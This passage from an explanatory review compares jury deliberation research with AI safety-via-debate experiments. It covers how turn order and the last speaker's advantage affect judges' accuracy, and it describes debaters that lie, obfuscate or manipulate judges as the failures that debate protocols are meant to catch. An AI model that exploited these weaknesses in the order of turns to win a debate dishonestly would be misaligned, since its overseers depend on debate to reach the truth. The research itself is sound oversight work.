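| 1–6 | 11 | 1 |
| 9 or more | 10 | 4 |

If juries with nine or more statements were no more likely than the rest to disagree with the judge, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. Diamond and colleagues found little evidence of systematic distortion, and the details of the four disagreements partly support them. Two were the accident cases in which jurors didn't know they could divide the blame, and the judges considered the other two evenly balanced. Still, jurors in the accident cases were talking themselves into a verdict before they knew the law, which is the danger critics described. Diamond and colleagues recommend fuller instructions at the start and a written reminder in the jury room.

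### Discussion can favour the later evidence

Norbert Kerr and Jiin Jung ran a more controlled experiment in 2018, described by Palo Alto University. They let some mock juries, but not others, briefly discuss a civil case between the plaintiff's evidence and the defendant's. They also varied whether the strong evidence came early or late and which side it favoured. Few other studies have tested whether a jury procedure changes the effect of evidence order.

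Juries that had discussed the case gave more weight to the evidence they heard afterwards, the opposite of what critics had feared. Overall, the rate of plaintiff verdicts differed by 26.5 percentage points between juries that could discuss the case and juries that couldn't. Kerr and Jung suggest that jurors treated the early evidence as already covered and concentrated on the newer evidence when they deliberated.

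This could explain why the Arizona studies found no overall change in verdicts. If discussion favours whatever comes later, it helps the defendant when the defence's late evidence is strong and the plaintiff when that evidence is weak. Across many different trials these effects could cancel out, so discussion could change some verdicts while the plaintiffs' success rate stayed about the same. The Arizona researchers could not vary when the strong evidence appeared, so they could not have separated these effects.

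Kerr and Jung's juries had only one discussion, halfway through a balanced case. Real jurors may talk every day of a trial, and Kerr and Jung acknowledge that regular discussions might produce less bias. They still consider a ban on such discussions the safest policy until someone tests that possibility. They doubt a judge's warning would solve the problem, because research on such warnings is discouraging.

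### Written questions for the verdict

Some judges give the jury a route to verdict, which the Scottish Government's review defines as a written series of mainly factual questions that leads to a legally justified verdict. In the Johnson case, the questions might be whether Johnson stabbed Caldwell, whether he meant to kill him, whether he had planned to, and whether he could have escaped. In the story model, a route to verdict helps with the last stage, when a juror compares the story with the legal definitions.

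Jurors need this help because deliberation is worse at correcting mistakes about the law than mistakes about the facts. The review reports that about a fifth of the statements about the law in Ellsworth's mock juries were seriously wrong and that other jurors rarely corrected them. In a 2012 study of 50 recorded civil juries, Diamond, Murphy and Rose found that jurors corrected 47% of one another's mistaken statements about the law. Individual jurors also skip parts of the legal test, as nearly all of Hastie's students did. A written list would make these omissions easier to notice.

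A list of questions can expose a gap in a story, such as the lack of any evidence that Johnson planned the killing. But jurors normally receive the list after the evidence, when many have already chosen a story. That story can influence every answer, much as a preferred verdict did in the Quest libel case. A juror convinced that Johnson went back to the bar for revenge may answer yes to the questions about both intent and planning because of that belief.

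## Does it matter whether a jury starts from the evidence or from a vote?

A juror who has settled on a story during the trial still has to agree on a verdict with eleven other people, some of whom have settled on a different story. How the jury begins its discussion may affect whether anyone looks for weak points in these stories. Hastie, Penrod and Pennington's *Inside the Jury* (1983) distinguishes two styles of deliberation. In verdict-driven deliberation, jurors vote early and then argue for their verdicts. In evidence-driven deliberation, they review the evidence and agree on what happened before they vote.

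### Two ways to discuss a razor

Suppose two juries are deciding the Johnson case, in which the pathologist found a folded razor in Caldwell's back pocket. The first jury starts with a show of hands and splits seven to five between murder and self-defence. "The razor was in his pocket," says a juror who voted for murder, "so Johnson made up the part about the razor." A juror who voted for self-defence answers that Caldwell threw the first punch, and the argument moves on to the knife.

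The second jury starts by asking what happened outside the bar. One juror says the razor was in Caldwell's pocket, so he probably never drew it. "But Johnson had seen it that afternoon," another says, "and he'd just been hit in the dark. Maybe he thought Caldwell was pulling it out again." The others find this likely, and the jury then asks for the first time which verdict fits a frightened man who was wrong about the razor.

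In the first jury, neither side has a reason to suggest that Johnson made an honest mistake. The suggestion would weaken one side's claim that he lied, and it would require the other side to concede that his testimony was wrong. Once jurors are arguing for verdicts, they can easily fail to mention a fact or possibility that helps neither side.

*Are Twelve Heads Better Than One?* (Ellsworth, 1989) reports something similar in 18 mock juries recorded discussing this case. They sometimes missed a major issue when no juror, or only one, favoured a verdict that depended on it. Most juries brought up the folded razor early and then dropped the subject. Later they considered whether somebody else had put the razor back in Caldwell's pocket, and decided this was far-fetched. A few then asked whether Johnson had believed the razor was out.

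Jurors also speak differently in the two styles. Moss (1984), in *Book Review*, writes that members of evidence-driven juries discussed the facts with several verdicts in mind, while members of verdict-driven juries collected facts to support the one they had chosen. Saltzburg (1985), in *Understanding the Jury with the Help of Social Science*, adds that evidence-driven juries worked towards a group story, while verdict-driven juries tended to develop individual stories and push for votes on them.

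### What the 69 juries did

*Inside the Jury* reports a study in which 828 people from Massachusetts jury pools watched the three-hour film of the Johnson trial and deliberated in 69 juries of twelve. The study mainly tested the decision rule, the number of jurors who must agree on a verdict, and randomly assigned 23 juries to each of three rules. In the results, which Saltzburg reproduces, no jury acquitted Johnson.

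| Votes needed | Average deliberation | First-degree murder | Second-degree murder | Manslaughter | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 | 138 minutes | 0 juries | 13 juries | 7 juries | 3 juries |
| 10 of 12 | 103 minutes | 5 juries | 13 juries | 5 juries | 0 juries |
| 8 of 12 | 75 minutes | 1 jury | 13 juries | 8 juries | 1 jury |

Juries that had to be unanimous took nearly twice as long as those that needed eight votes, and they discussed the evidence and the law more thoroughly. Jurors on juries that needed only eight or ten votes considered their deliberations less careful and less serious. But confidence was highest in the juries that needed ten votes, where even the dissenters were more confident than members of unanimous juries.

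These comparisons are between decision rules, not deliberation styles. The researchers identified each jury's style from the recordings. *Jury Decision Making*, a review of 206 studies of deliberating juries by Devine, Clayton and colleagues (2001), reports that 28% of juries were verdict-driven, 35% evidence-driven and 38% mixed. Hastie and colleagues judged that the verdict-driven juries were more hurried, discussed the case less vigorously and were worse at connecting the testimony to the law.

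These differences don't show that voting early makes a jury careless, because nobody assigned the styles. Jurors who are already careful may be more likely to postpone the vote and to discuss the case well. The decision rule also complicates the comparison, because juries under a majority rule were slightly more likely to be verdict-driven and would probably have finished sooner whatever their style.

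The study also doesn't show which style produces better verdicts. Legal experts the researchers consulted thought second-degree murder was the correct verdict and first-degree murder was too harsh given the evidence. All six first-degree verdicts came from majority-rule juries, and Moss reports that each of those juries seriously misunderstood the judge's instructions. But even if the decision rule made no difference, there would be about an 8% chance of all six coming from majority-rule juries. Also, 28% of jurors in the juries that needed ten votes favored first-degree murder at the start, compared with 21% in the unanimous juries.

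Saltzburg doubts there was a correct verdict. He thinks a reasonable jury could have chosen any of the four, and that the experts may have preferred second-degree murder because the real jury chose it. Real juries may often return that verdict as a compromise, since they usually have to be unanimous.

Hastie and colleagues nevertheless recommended that judges tell jurors to begin by reviewing the evidence and to avoid early or frequent votes. Moss sees no reason why judges couldn't do this routinely. Giving the instruction would take little effort, but none of the 69 juries received it, so the study can't show whether it would work.

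### Is postponing the vote better?

Ellsworth's juries, which saw a shortened version of the same film, provide a second comparison. Nine voted almost immediately. The other nine held no vote until they had made at least about 250 separate points, and four of them never voted during their hour of discussion, even though the experimenter had told everyone that most juries begin with a straw vote.

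The juries that waited to vote talked more, brought up more facts and spent more time on the important issues, but no more time on the law. Here too the jurors chose when to vote, so Ellsworth's study has the same weakness as *Inside the Jury*. Both studies also used the Johnson case, and neither shows how common each style is in real trials.

An early vote had some benefits. Ellsworth found that discussion was slightly better organised after one, because jurors with moderate views often asked those at the extremes to explain themselves. Juries that postponed the vote wandered from topic to topic. A vote can also stop jurors from assuming that everyone shares their story. If most jurors share a story, an evidence-driven jury might agree on it quickly without testing it, and the one person who doubts it might never speak.

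Devine and colleagues cite one experiment, by Kameda in 1991, that assigned juries a style. The juries decided a civil case with two legal criteria. Some used an "elemental" style, in which jurors made their own judgments before discussing the case, and others used a "compound" style, in which the whole jury considered both criteria. Elemental juries found the defendant liable more often than compound juries when the law required both criteria, and less often when either one was enough.

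A jury could produce this pattern by adding up its members' opinions on each criterion separately. Suppose a driver is liable only if he was careless and caused the injury. One juror accepts both points, a second accepts only carelessness and a third accepts only causation. Two jurors accept each point, so a jury that follows the majority on each point finds the driver liable, although only one juror thinks he is.

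The experiment shows that a jury's procedure can change its verdict. Devine and colleagues treat the elemental style as verdict-driven and the compound style as evidence-driven, but the match is only approximate, because neither style is the same as voting first or agreeing on a story first. Their review lists deliberation style among the topics that need more research before anyone can draw firm conclusions.

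The evidence on hung juries, which fail to reach a verdict, is also thin. Only four of the 69 juries in *Inside the Jury* hung, too few to compare deliberation styles. In a 1985 study by Holstein, juries that considered more theories of the defendant's behaviour took longer and were more likely to hang. Considering several theories may make agreement harder, or juries that already disagree may produce more of them.

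Jurors' satisfaction is also a poor test of deliberation style. Burkhalter and Black (2019) examined 267 real jurors' accounts of deliberating in municipal criminal cases and found a direct link between the quality of deliberation and jurors' satisfaction. But the jurors were describing their own deliberations, so those who were happy with the result may have remembered the discussion more favourably.

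### How often does the first majority win?

How the discussion begins may matter little if the first vote nearly always decides the outcome. In a study published in the 1960s, Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel used interviews with jurors to reconstruct the first ballot in 225 real trials. When that ballot had a majority, the jury reached the majority's verdict more than 90% of the time. Many later studies have found much the same.

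Devine and colleagues pooled results from studies, most of them with mock juries, that recorded jurors' first preferences. The table groups their figures for juries of twelve.

| Jurors who first favoured guilty | Juries | Convicted | Acquitted | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 86 | 98% | 0% | 2% |
| 10–11 | 42 | 81% | 0% | 19% |
| 8–9 | 44 | 36% | 7% | 57% |
| 5–7 | 83 | 14% | 41% | 45% |
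| 3–4 | 32 | 0% | 78% | 22% |
| 1–2 | 26 | 0% | 92% | 8% |
| 0 | 35 | 3% | 97% | 0% |

Among juries that began with a majority but weren't unanimous, the majority's verdict won in 93% of those that reached a verdict, but in only 61% overall. So a minority seldom wins, but it often prevents a verdict. Real juries hang much less often than mock juries, which researchers typically give only half an hour to deliberate, so the 93% may be closer to what happens in court.

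The direction of the majority also matters. Of the 24 juries that began with seven votes for guilt, two convicted, while 14 of the 21 that began with seven votes for acquittal acquitted. *A Jury of One* also reports that minorities who favour acquittal persuade others more easily than those who favour conviction. This leniency may be weaker in court. In one field study reviewed by Devine and colleagues, 71% of 24 evenly split juries convicted.

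A majority can win without pressuring anyone, because the evidence that persuaded it may later persuade the remaining jurors. In *Juror First Votes in Criminal Trials*, Hannaford-Agor, Garvey and colleagues analyzed 3,000 jurors in four American metropolitan areas and found that jurors were more likely to vote guilty on the first ballot when the evidence was stronger.

A larger faction also tends to produce more arguments. In 1984, Stasser and colleagues set up mock juries that began with a two-thirds majority and had two members of that majority argue for the opposite verdict. Jurors changed their minds according to how many arguments they heard for each side, not how many jurors had initially favored it. This could be a problem when jurors share the same early story, because they will hear many arguments for it and few against it, even if it is wrong.

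### What can a minority add?

When a verdict must be unanimous, the majority has a reason to keep listening. Among the juries in *Inside the Jury* that had to be unanimous, a quarter of all corrections of mistakes happened after one faction had reached eight members, when a jury under the eight-vote rule could have stopped. More than 30% of these juries ended with a different verdict from the one those eight had favoured.

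Dissenters also hold out better when they can find one another. Kameda and Sugimori (1995), whose experiment Devine and colleagues describe, set up six-person mock juries that were split four to two over a death-penalty case. Some juries first met in two groups of three, with both dissenters in the same group, where they were the majority. These juries never chose the death penalty and usually deadlocked. Juries that met as a group of six from the start usually chose it. Devine and colleagues suggest that evidence-driven discussion might also help dissenters by letting them find their allies before the first vote puts them in the minority.

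The order of voting can also affect the verdict if jurors vote in turn. In a 1988 experiment by James Davis and colleagues, evenly split mock juries acquitted 75% of the time when those who favoured acquittal voted first and 61% when those who favoured guilt did. Juries whose members voted simultaneously acquitted 69% of the time. In early polls, a juror who favoured acquittal and voted right after three guilty votes was five times as likely to switch as a comparable juror in a simultaneous vote. Jurors can avoid this effect by writing down their votes before anyone announces one.

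### Does deliberation reduce order effects?

Deliberation is good at correcting mistakes that only some jurors make. After an hour's discussion, Ellsworth's jurors answered an average of 8.8 of 14 factual questions correctly, more than people who had watched the film without deliberating. But they did no better than the people who hadn't deliberated on questions about the judge's instructions.

An order effect is harder to correct because all the jurors heard the evidence in the same order. If the last witness seems more convincing than he should, he may seem so to all twelve, and none of them has heard a different order for comparison.

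Voting can then make the effect of evidence order larger. Suppose eleven people vote independently and the majority decides. If each has a 50% chance of voting guilty, the group convicts 50% of the time. If a different order of evidence raises each person's chance to 60%, the group convicts 75% of the time, so a 10-point effect on individuals becomes a 25-point effect on verdicts. In a weak case, raising each person's chance from 10% to 20% raises the group's conviction rate only from almost zero to about 1%. Real jurors influence one another and usually need more than a bare majority, so these figures only illustrate how a shared bias can grow in a close case.

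According to the Condorcet jury theorem, if each person is more likely than not to be right and they judge independently, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. *Should juries deliberate?* argues that discussion destroys this independence and that unstructured deliberation can make group judgments worse. But preventing deliberation wouldn't remove any bias jurors share from hearing the evidence in the same order.

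No published experiment seems to have run the most direct test, which would present the same evidence in two orders to different juries and record each juror's verdict before and after deliberation. Devine and colleagues reviewed research up to 1999 and found only two studies of how the sequence of a jury's own tasks affects its decisions. In one, mock juries considered three charges from most to least serious or the other way round. They convicted more often on the middle charge when they had started with the most serious one, so deliberation did not protect them from that kind of order effect.

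Kerr and Jung's experiment on discussion during the trial comes closest to a test with evidence. The recency effect that Palo Alto University describes appeared in the juries' final verdicts, so deliberating at the end of the trial did not remove it.

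## How are turns ordered in AI debate, and what does the last speaker gain?

Convention and the burden of proof settle most of the order of speakers in a trial. Neither side in an AI debate carries a burden of proof, so the designer has to choose the order on other grounds. Irving and colleagues hope honesty will win because it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Turn order matters here because a debater can refute a lie only if it has a turn after the lie appears.

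Irving and colleagues give the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped listening after Alice's objection would have chosen Alaska for a bad reason. Irving and colleagues therefore want a debate to continue until one side resigns because nothing it could add would change the judge's mind. In practice, most experiments stop after a fixed number of rounds, so the final claims go unanswered.

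### Three rounds in two formats

*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) defines the two main formats. In a sequential debate, Alice writes first in each round, and Bob reads her new argument before replying. In a simultaneous debate, both write at once and have seen only the earlier rounds. The table shows which of the opponent's arguments each debater has seen before writing. A1 is Alice's first argument, B1 is Bob's first, and so on.

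| Round | Alice, in either format | Bob, sequential | Bob, simultaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A1 | None |
| 2 | B1 | A1, A2 | A1 |
| 3 | B1, B2 | A1, A2, A3 | A1, A2 |

Alice can answer two of Bob's arguments in either format, but only the sequential format lets Bob answer all three of Alice's.

Suppose Alice saves the passport objection for round 3. In a sequential debate, Bob can mention the expedited service and then add that every hotel in Alaska is full. The judge never learns whether Alice had an answer to that. In a simultaneous debate, Alice and Bob make their passport and hotel claims at the same time, and neither can reply. The judge may reject Bali over a problem that Bob could have solved in one sentence. Simultaneous debate therefore gives both sides an unanswered last claim, instead of only the second speaker.

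Simultaneous turns stop Bob from tailoring an argument to Alice's newest one. They leave any recency effect in place, because the judge still reads one argument before the other. Alice's always came first in Kenton and colleagues' transcripts. A designer can address this by order swapping, which means showing the judge the same debate again with the debaters' order reversed. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* that this works only for simultaneous debates. In a sequential debate, Bob's replies would appear before the arguments they answer.

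### Turn rules in published debates

In the original 2018 proposal, the debaters alternated. Irving and colleagues realised that this could favour either the first or the second speaker. They suggested simultaneous statements as one remedy, but warned that this might make the game noisier or harder for the systems to learn.

Many later experiments used simultaneous turns. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, ran three rounds of simultaneous arguments, each limited to 150 words. In one version, the judge could comment or ask questions after each round. They also used order swapping when the judge was an AI model. Kenton and colleagues used simultaneous turns in their main experiments and ran sequential debates for comparison. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker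 AI Models Do Not*, used three simultaneous turns per debater with order swapping. They avoided sequential turns because their 2025 experiments had found a bias towards the second speaker.

Some experiments still use alternating turns. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) staged debates about detective stories in six turns, with side A always first. Each side described the scene, then argued that its suspect was guilty, then rebutted the other side. The rebuttals could reinterpret evidence but not introduce any, much like the limits some American courts place on a prosecutor's rebuttal. Side B therefore had the last word but could not use it to raise new evidence that side A had no chance to answer. Side A argued for the real culprit in two of the four stories and for an innocent suspect in the other two, so speaking last did not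 consistently help either correct or incorrect answers.

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) give the two systems different jobs to try to stop a dishonest debater from winning by breaking its case into steps so difficult that the opponent can't find the faulty one. The prover answers the question and divides its case into smaller claims, and the estimator gives each claim a probability. The prover then picks one claim to pursue and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with smaller and smaller claims until they reach one that a human can judge directly.

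The prover moves last, but it places a bet instead of making a speech. Suppose the estimator gives the final claim a 60% probability and the prover says this is too low. If the human finds the claim true, the prover gains 0.4 and the estimator loses 0.4. If the human finds it false, the prover loses 0.6. Because the human checks the claim the bet depends on, no closing argument goes unanswered.

### Letting the judge decide when to stop

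*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) combined the two formats and let the judge choose the length. People debated questions about a short story that the judge had not read, and the researchers also tested an AI model as the debater. Both debaters wrote their opening statements simultaneously, then the judge, debater A and debater B took turns in that order until the judge ended the debate. The judge saw neither debater's latest speech until both had finished, because dishonest debaters often took longer to write and the delay could have revealed who they were.

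In each turn, the judge commented on the arguments and gave a probability for each answer. The judge's final score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. For a judge who gives the correct answer 80%, one more round pays for itself only if it raises that figure to about 83%.

This rule makes it riskier for debater B to exaggerate, because B doesn't know which speech will be the last and the other debater may be able to reply in the next round. The protection is incomplete, because both debaters see the judge's probabilities and can guess that a judge who is nearly certain is about to stop. Debater B also still speaks last unless the judge stops after the opening statements.

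Stopping early has its own drawback. In 33% of the judges' mistakes, the judge had stopped after a single round or immediately after switching to the other answer. The debaters then had no chance to correct the judge's latest reasoning, so in effect the judge had the last word. Stopping early may not have caused these mistakes, since judges may also have stopped early in many debates they got right. But the figure fits the holiday example, in which the judge could feel sure of Alaska just before Bob mentions the expedited passport service.

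### Why speaking last helps even with an unbiased judge

Most of the research on jurors is about whether late evidence gets too much weight. Kovařík and Carey (2019) prove in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* that speaking last can help even if the judge gives every fact its proper weight.

In their model, feature debate, a list of facts called features describes the world. The correct answer is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on some of them. Both debaters know all the facts, and each commits to an answer. They then take turns revealing one fact each for a fixed number of rounds, with a random choice of who starts. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies about the facts, on the assumption that the opponent would point out a lie and the judge could check it. The judge updates by Bayes' rule, and debater 1 scores

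|final belief − answer 2| − |final belief − answer 1|

Debater 2 scores the same amount with the opposite sign, so the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins.

Suppose a judge must estimate the probability that a bridge is safe. The bridge has two beams, and the judge knows that each has a 20% chance of a crack and, independently, a 50% chance of a steel brace. The bridge is safe unless a beam is cracked and has no brace. Each beam therefore has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and the judge starts out 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% sure that the bridge is safe. In fact, both beams are cracked and braced, so the correct answer is 100%. Each debater can reveal one fact. The "safe" debater wants the judge's final estimate to be high, and the "unsafe" debater wants it to be low.

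| Last speaker | First fact | Second fact | Judge's final belief that the bridge is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" debater | Beam A has a brace | Beam B has a crack | 50% |
| "Safe" debater | Beam A has a crack | Beam A has a brace | 90% |

When the "safe" debater goes first, it can defend only one beam, and its opponent attacks the other. When it goes last, it sees which crack its opponent raises and reveals the matching brace. Neither debater could do better with a different fact. If their answers were 50% and 90%, whichever spoke last would score 0.4 and the other −0.4. This is an example of Kovařík and Carey's last-mover result, which says that if both debaters choose their answers and facts as well as possible, the one who speaks last can expect to gain the distance between the two answers.

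The proof rests on a standard inequality. Let b(x, y) be the judge's final belief when the "safe" debater reveals x and the "unsafe" debater reveals y. Then

maxₓ minᵧ b(x, y) ≤ minᵧ maxₓ b(x, y)

The left side is the result when the "safe" debater chooses first (50%), and the right side is the result when it chooses second (90%). Seeing the opponent's move can't hurt a debater that uses the information well, because it can still make the choice it would have made first. The defence lawyers in the sentencing experiments did not use the information well, because hearing the prosecutor's demand drew their own recommendations towards it. Kovařík and Carey also accept that anchoring and framing could favour the first speaker in some real debates.

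Recency plays no part in the bridge example, because the judge would end at 50% after hearing about beam A's brace and beam B's crack in either order. Turn order matters because it changes which facts the debaters reveal, so removing a recency effect from the judge wouldn't change the 40-point gap. The model judge's one weakness is that it treats the facts as if nobody had picked them to persuade. A shrewder judge would allow for that selection but still couldn't tell from those two facts whether beam B has a brace.

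The pixel game that Irving and colleagues ran in 2018 shows a similar advantage. The judge saw all the revealed pixels together, with no sign of which came last. In six-pixel games where the liar had to commit to a particular wrong digit in advance, the honest debater won 90.4% of the time when it moved second and 87.4% when it moved first. Without that commitment, the figures were 81.5% and 67.4%, so moving second helped the honest debater much more when the liar could adapt the lie during the game.

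Kovařík and Carey prove that the last speaker's advantage disappears when each fact is independent evidence, like the fingerprint and the alibi in the earlier Bayesian example. Each debater then does best by revealing its strongest facts, whatever the other reveals. The facts in the bridge example are not independent, because a brace matters only if the beam has a crack. The value of a rebuttal likewise depends on the claim it answers, so the advantage is likely to appear in the kind of exchange that debate is meant to encourage.

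More rounds can also remove the effect of turn order. If each debater could reveal two facts, the "safe" debater could reveal both braces, and the judge would reach 100% whichever debater spoke first.

Simultaneous turns would give neither side an advantage on average in the one-fact debate, but they wouldn't make it accurate. Each debater would have to guess which beam the other was about to mention. If both chose at random, half the debates would end at 90% and half at 50%. In the debates that ended at 50%, neither debater would have a turn left to mention beam B's brace. The result would depend on luck, which is one way a simultaneous game can be noisier.

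### Reversing the order as a warning sign

Based on this result, Kovařík and Carey suggest reversing the order as a check. If the debaters' scores change a lot, the debate is probably not tracking the truth. In the bridge example, the final beliefs of 50% and 90% are both wrong, and at most one could have been right because the bridge is the same in both debates.

In their model, the worst possible error is at least half the gap. The debaters can do equally well with any answer from 50% to 90%, so even if the truth were 70%, the midpoint, the winning answer could be off by 20 points. Here the truth is 100%, so the answer could be off by 50.

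A small gap between the two orders doesn't show that a debate is working. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of three switches are on, and the judge thinks each is equally likely to be on or off. If each debater reveals one switch, the third remains unknown and the judge stays at 50% in either order, although the correct answer is 0% or 100%. The gap would also be small if a debater could win with a persuasive lie from either position.

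As another check, Irving and colleagues propose asking for the judge's opinion at different points in the debate. If each new statement still changes that opinion at the end, they say, debate isn't working. Kovařík and Carey describe an extreme case, a debate about whether the number of switches that are on is odd or even. Every switch is on, but the judge expects nearly all of them to be off. Each switch a debater reveals changes the answer the judge thinks likely. The judge is confident every time, and the last speaker decides the result.

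However, asking judges for their opinion after every item could cause some of the swings it is meant to detect, because it encourages them to give more weight to the latest item. A designer could avoid this by stopping the debate at different points for different judges and asking each judge only once.

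## What happens when the turn order of an AI debate is changed?

Kovařík and Carey's proof that the last speaker can gain assumes that debaters choose every fact perfectly. Experiments with language models have had mixed results. In one, taking turns made no clear difference to judges' accuracy, and in another, the second debater usually won. In a third, people judged more accurately when the correct side spoke first.

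### Taking turns or writing at once

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared sequential debates, in which the second debater gets an extra reply, with simultaneous ones. Two copies of Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 argued for opposite answers to questions from nine tasks, including reading comprehension, mathematics and logic. Four models served as judges, three of them weaker than the debaters. The judges' accuracy did not differ significantly between the two formats, and the researchers concluded that the extra reply is unimportant.

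Accuracy alone can't show this, because an advantage for the second debater helps that debater both when it is right and when it is wrong, and the two effects on accuracy can cancel out over many questions. The table gives an example with invented numbers, in which the correct side speaks first in half the debates.

| | No order effect | Second debater gains 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when the correct side speaks first | 70% | 60% |
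| Accuracy when the correct side speaks second | 70% | 80% |
| Average accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Debates won by the second debater | 50% | 60% |

To detect the advantage, a researcher has to count wins by position or split accuracy by which side spoke first.

Two other results from the study are better evidence that the extra reply helped little. Cutting debates from three rounds to one made no significant difference to accuracy. In a one-round simultaneous debate neither debater replies to the other, so the judges apparently gained little from replies of any kind. Kenton and colleagues also read 12 debates about logic problems in which the strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's case, but a final reply doesn't help much if the judge can't follow it.

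The researchers also tested whether judging each question in both orders improves accuracy. They generated a new debate for the reversed order instead of using order swapping. Accuracy did not change significantly, although the results varied slightly less. Many judges favoured one position, and more so in debate than when they answered questions in other ways. One debater always defended the first answer listed and appeared first in the transcript, so the judges could have been responding to either the order of the answers or the order of the speakers.

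Kenton and colleagues concluded that choosing at random which answer goes first is enough, and this takes half as many judgements as using both orders. Khan and colleagues had recommended both, but in their single-order debates the correct answer always came first. A judge that favoured the first position would therefore have looked more accurate than it was. Random assignment removes this distortion from an average over many questions, but a single verdict may still depend on which answer went first.

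All these models are now old, and a stronger judge might make more use of a final reply.

### Does the second debater win more often?

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) counted wins by position. They used 145 subjective questions, mostly moral dilemmas, such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam. Four models debated one another in all six pairings, with three turns each, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate. Each pair held 290 sequential debates, two per question so that each model opened once.

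The second debater won significantly more than half the debates in five of the six pairings. With 290 debates, about 162 wins (56%) would be significant, and the five results were well above that. The exception was GPT-o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash, the most one-sided pairing. GPT-o3 won 76% of those debates, so speaking order had less room to change the result.

However, how the debaters got their answers could also have produced this pattern. The first debater chose which answer to defend, and the second had to take the other. Before choosing, the first debater read a description of the judge written to conflict with that model's own views. For example, a model that put duty above revenge might read that the judge approved of vigilante justice. The models often switched to the answer they expected such a judge to like. But the researchers never gave the real judge this personality and only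 told it to be objective.

As a result, the second debater often defended the answer that the first debater had originally favored. The judge may well have favored it too. On the average question, the judge gave the same answer in about 86% of its twelve verdicts, whichever models were debating. If the second debater had the judge's preferred answer in 65% of debates, it would win about 61% of all debates (0.65 × 0.86 + 0.35 × 0.14) even if order made no difference. The 65% is invented, but the calculation shows that a moderate imbalance could account for a significant result. Having each model open once balances the models' abilities, but it doesn't separate the effect of speaking second from the effect of getting the answer that the first debater rejected.

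Carro and colleagues also ran simultaneous debates, in which both models defended both answers and the judge saw each debate in both orders. They averaged the results from the two orders, which cancels any effect of position instead of measuring it. The format modestly affected the models' ranking. GPT-o3 came first and Claude Sonnet 4 second in both formats, but the bottom two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, swapped places. GPT-4o scored −60 in sequential debates and −35 in simultaneous ones, while Gemini 2.0 Flash scored −54 and −88 (higher is better).

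The questions had no correct answers, so the study can't measure accuracy. If the second debater has an advantage, these results don't show whether that advantage leads judges to worse decisions.

### People judging detective stories

The detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues did have correct answers. Each of 369 people read one debate, without having read the story, and chose which side was accusing the real culprit. They were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Most of the debates contained a deliberate manipulation, such as needless jargon on one side. Among the 72 people who read a debate without any manipulation, the gap was larger (75% against 32%).

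The weakness is that the culprit's accuser always went first in two of the four stories and always second in the other two. Comparing the two orders therefore also means comparing two different pairs of stories, and one pair may have been harder to judge. Liu and colleagues argue in their appendix that balancing the order across stories prevents this confusion, but four stories are too few for that.

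The p-value of less than .001 doesn't solve the problem, because it was calculated as if each of the 369 people were a separate test of speaking order. Accuracy was highest in the two stories where the culprit's accuser went first. Even if order had no effect, this would have a one in six chance of happening, because there are six ways to pick two stories from four.

The next table gives two ways to check whether difficulty explains the gap. The stories came from a website where readers of the full text vote on who is guilty. The first column of percentages shows the share of votes for the two accused suspects that went to the real culprit. The last column shows how six AI models judged the same debates. The figures for people cover the 242 whose written explanations the researchers analysed.

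| Story | Side accusing the culprit | Readers of the full story | People judging a debate | AI models judging a debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing quarterback | First | 84% | 72% | 51% |
| Diamond necklace | First | 53% | 66% | 34% |
| Stolen trophy | Second | 86% | 51% | 71% |
| Missing briefcase | Second | 58% | 29% | 56% |

The website's readers found the quarterback and trophy stories about equally easy, and the necklace and briefcase stories about equally hard. In both pairs, people who judged a debate did much better when the culprit's accuser spoke first. This makes it more plausible that speaking first is a real advantage.

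A debate can be harder to judge than the story behind it, because the judge sees only the facts that the debaters mention. The necklace debates included a useful physical clue, the marks that one guest's high heels could have left in the bedroom carpet. Among people who explained their verdict in that story, those who relied on physical evidence were right 85% of the time, compared with 25% for the others. Hardly anyone cited physical evidence in the trophy and briefcase debates. Those debates may have given people less useful evidence, regardless of who spoke first.

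The AI models showed the opposite pattern. Together, they reached the right verdict 63% of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke second and 43% when it spoke first. The researchers had used the same models to select the manipulated debates, keeping a debate only if the manipulation persuaded at least one model and dissuaded none. They applied this test to both sides, so it doesn't obviously favour the second speaker. The people and the models read the same debates, so the opposite patterns can't be explained by some debates being harder for both. Either the two kinds of judge respond differently to order, or they find different arguments convincing.

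Participants also chose the manipulated side more often when it spoke first (67%) than when it spoke second (50%). This difference mostly reflects the same general preference for side A, which always spoke first, so it adds little separate evidence of an order effect. Side A may have had the more persuasive case in several stories, and some undecided participants may have picked A because of its label.

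### Agents that have to agree

The first speaker has a clearer advantage in multi-agent debate, a different kind of AI debate in which several models discuss a question and try to agree on the answer. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) put one strong model in a group with two copies of a weaker one. The three spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, and the majority's final answer was taken as the group's. The researchers tested ten combinations of models on 798 multiple-choice questions, with the strong model speaking either first or last.

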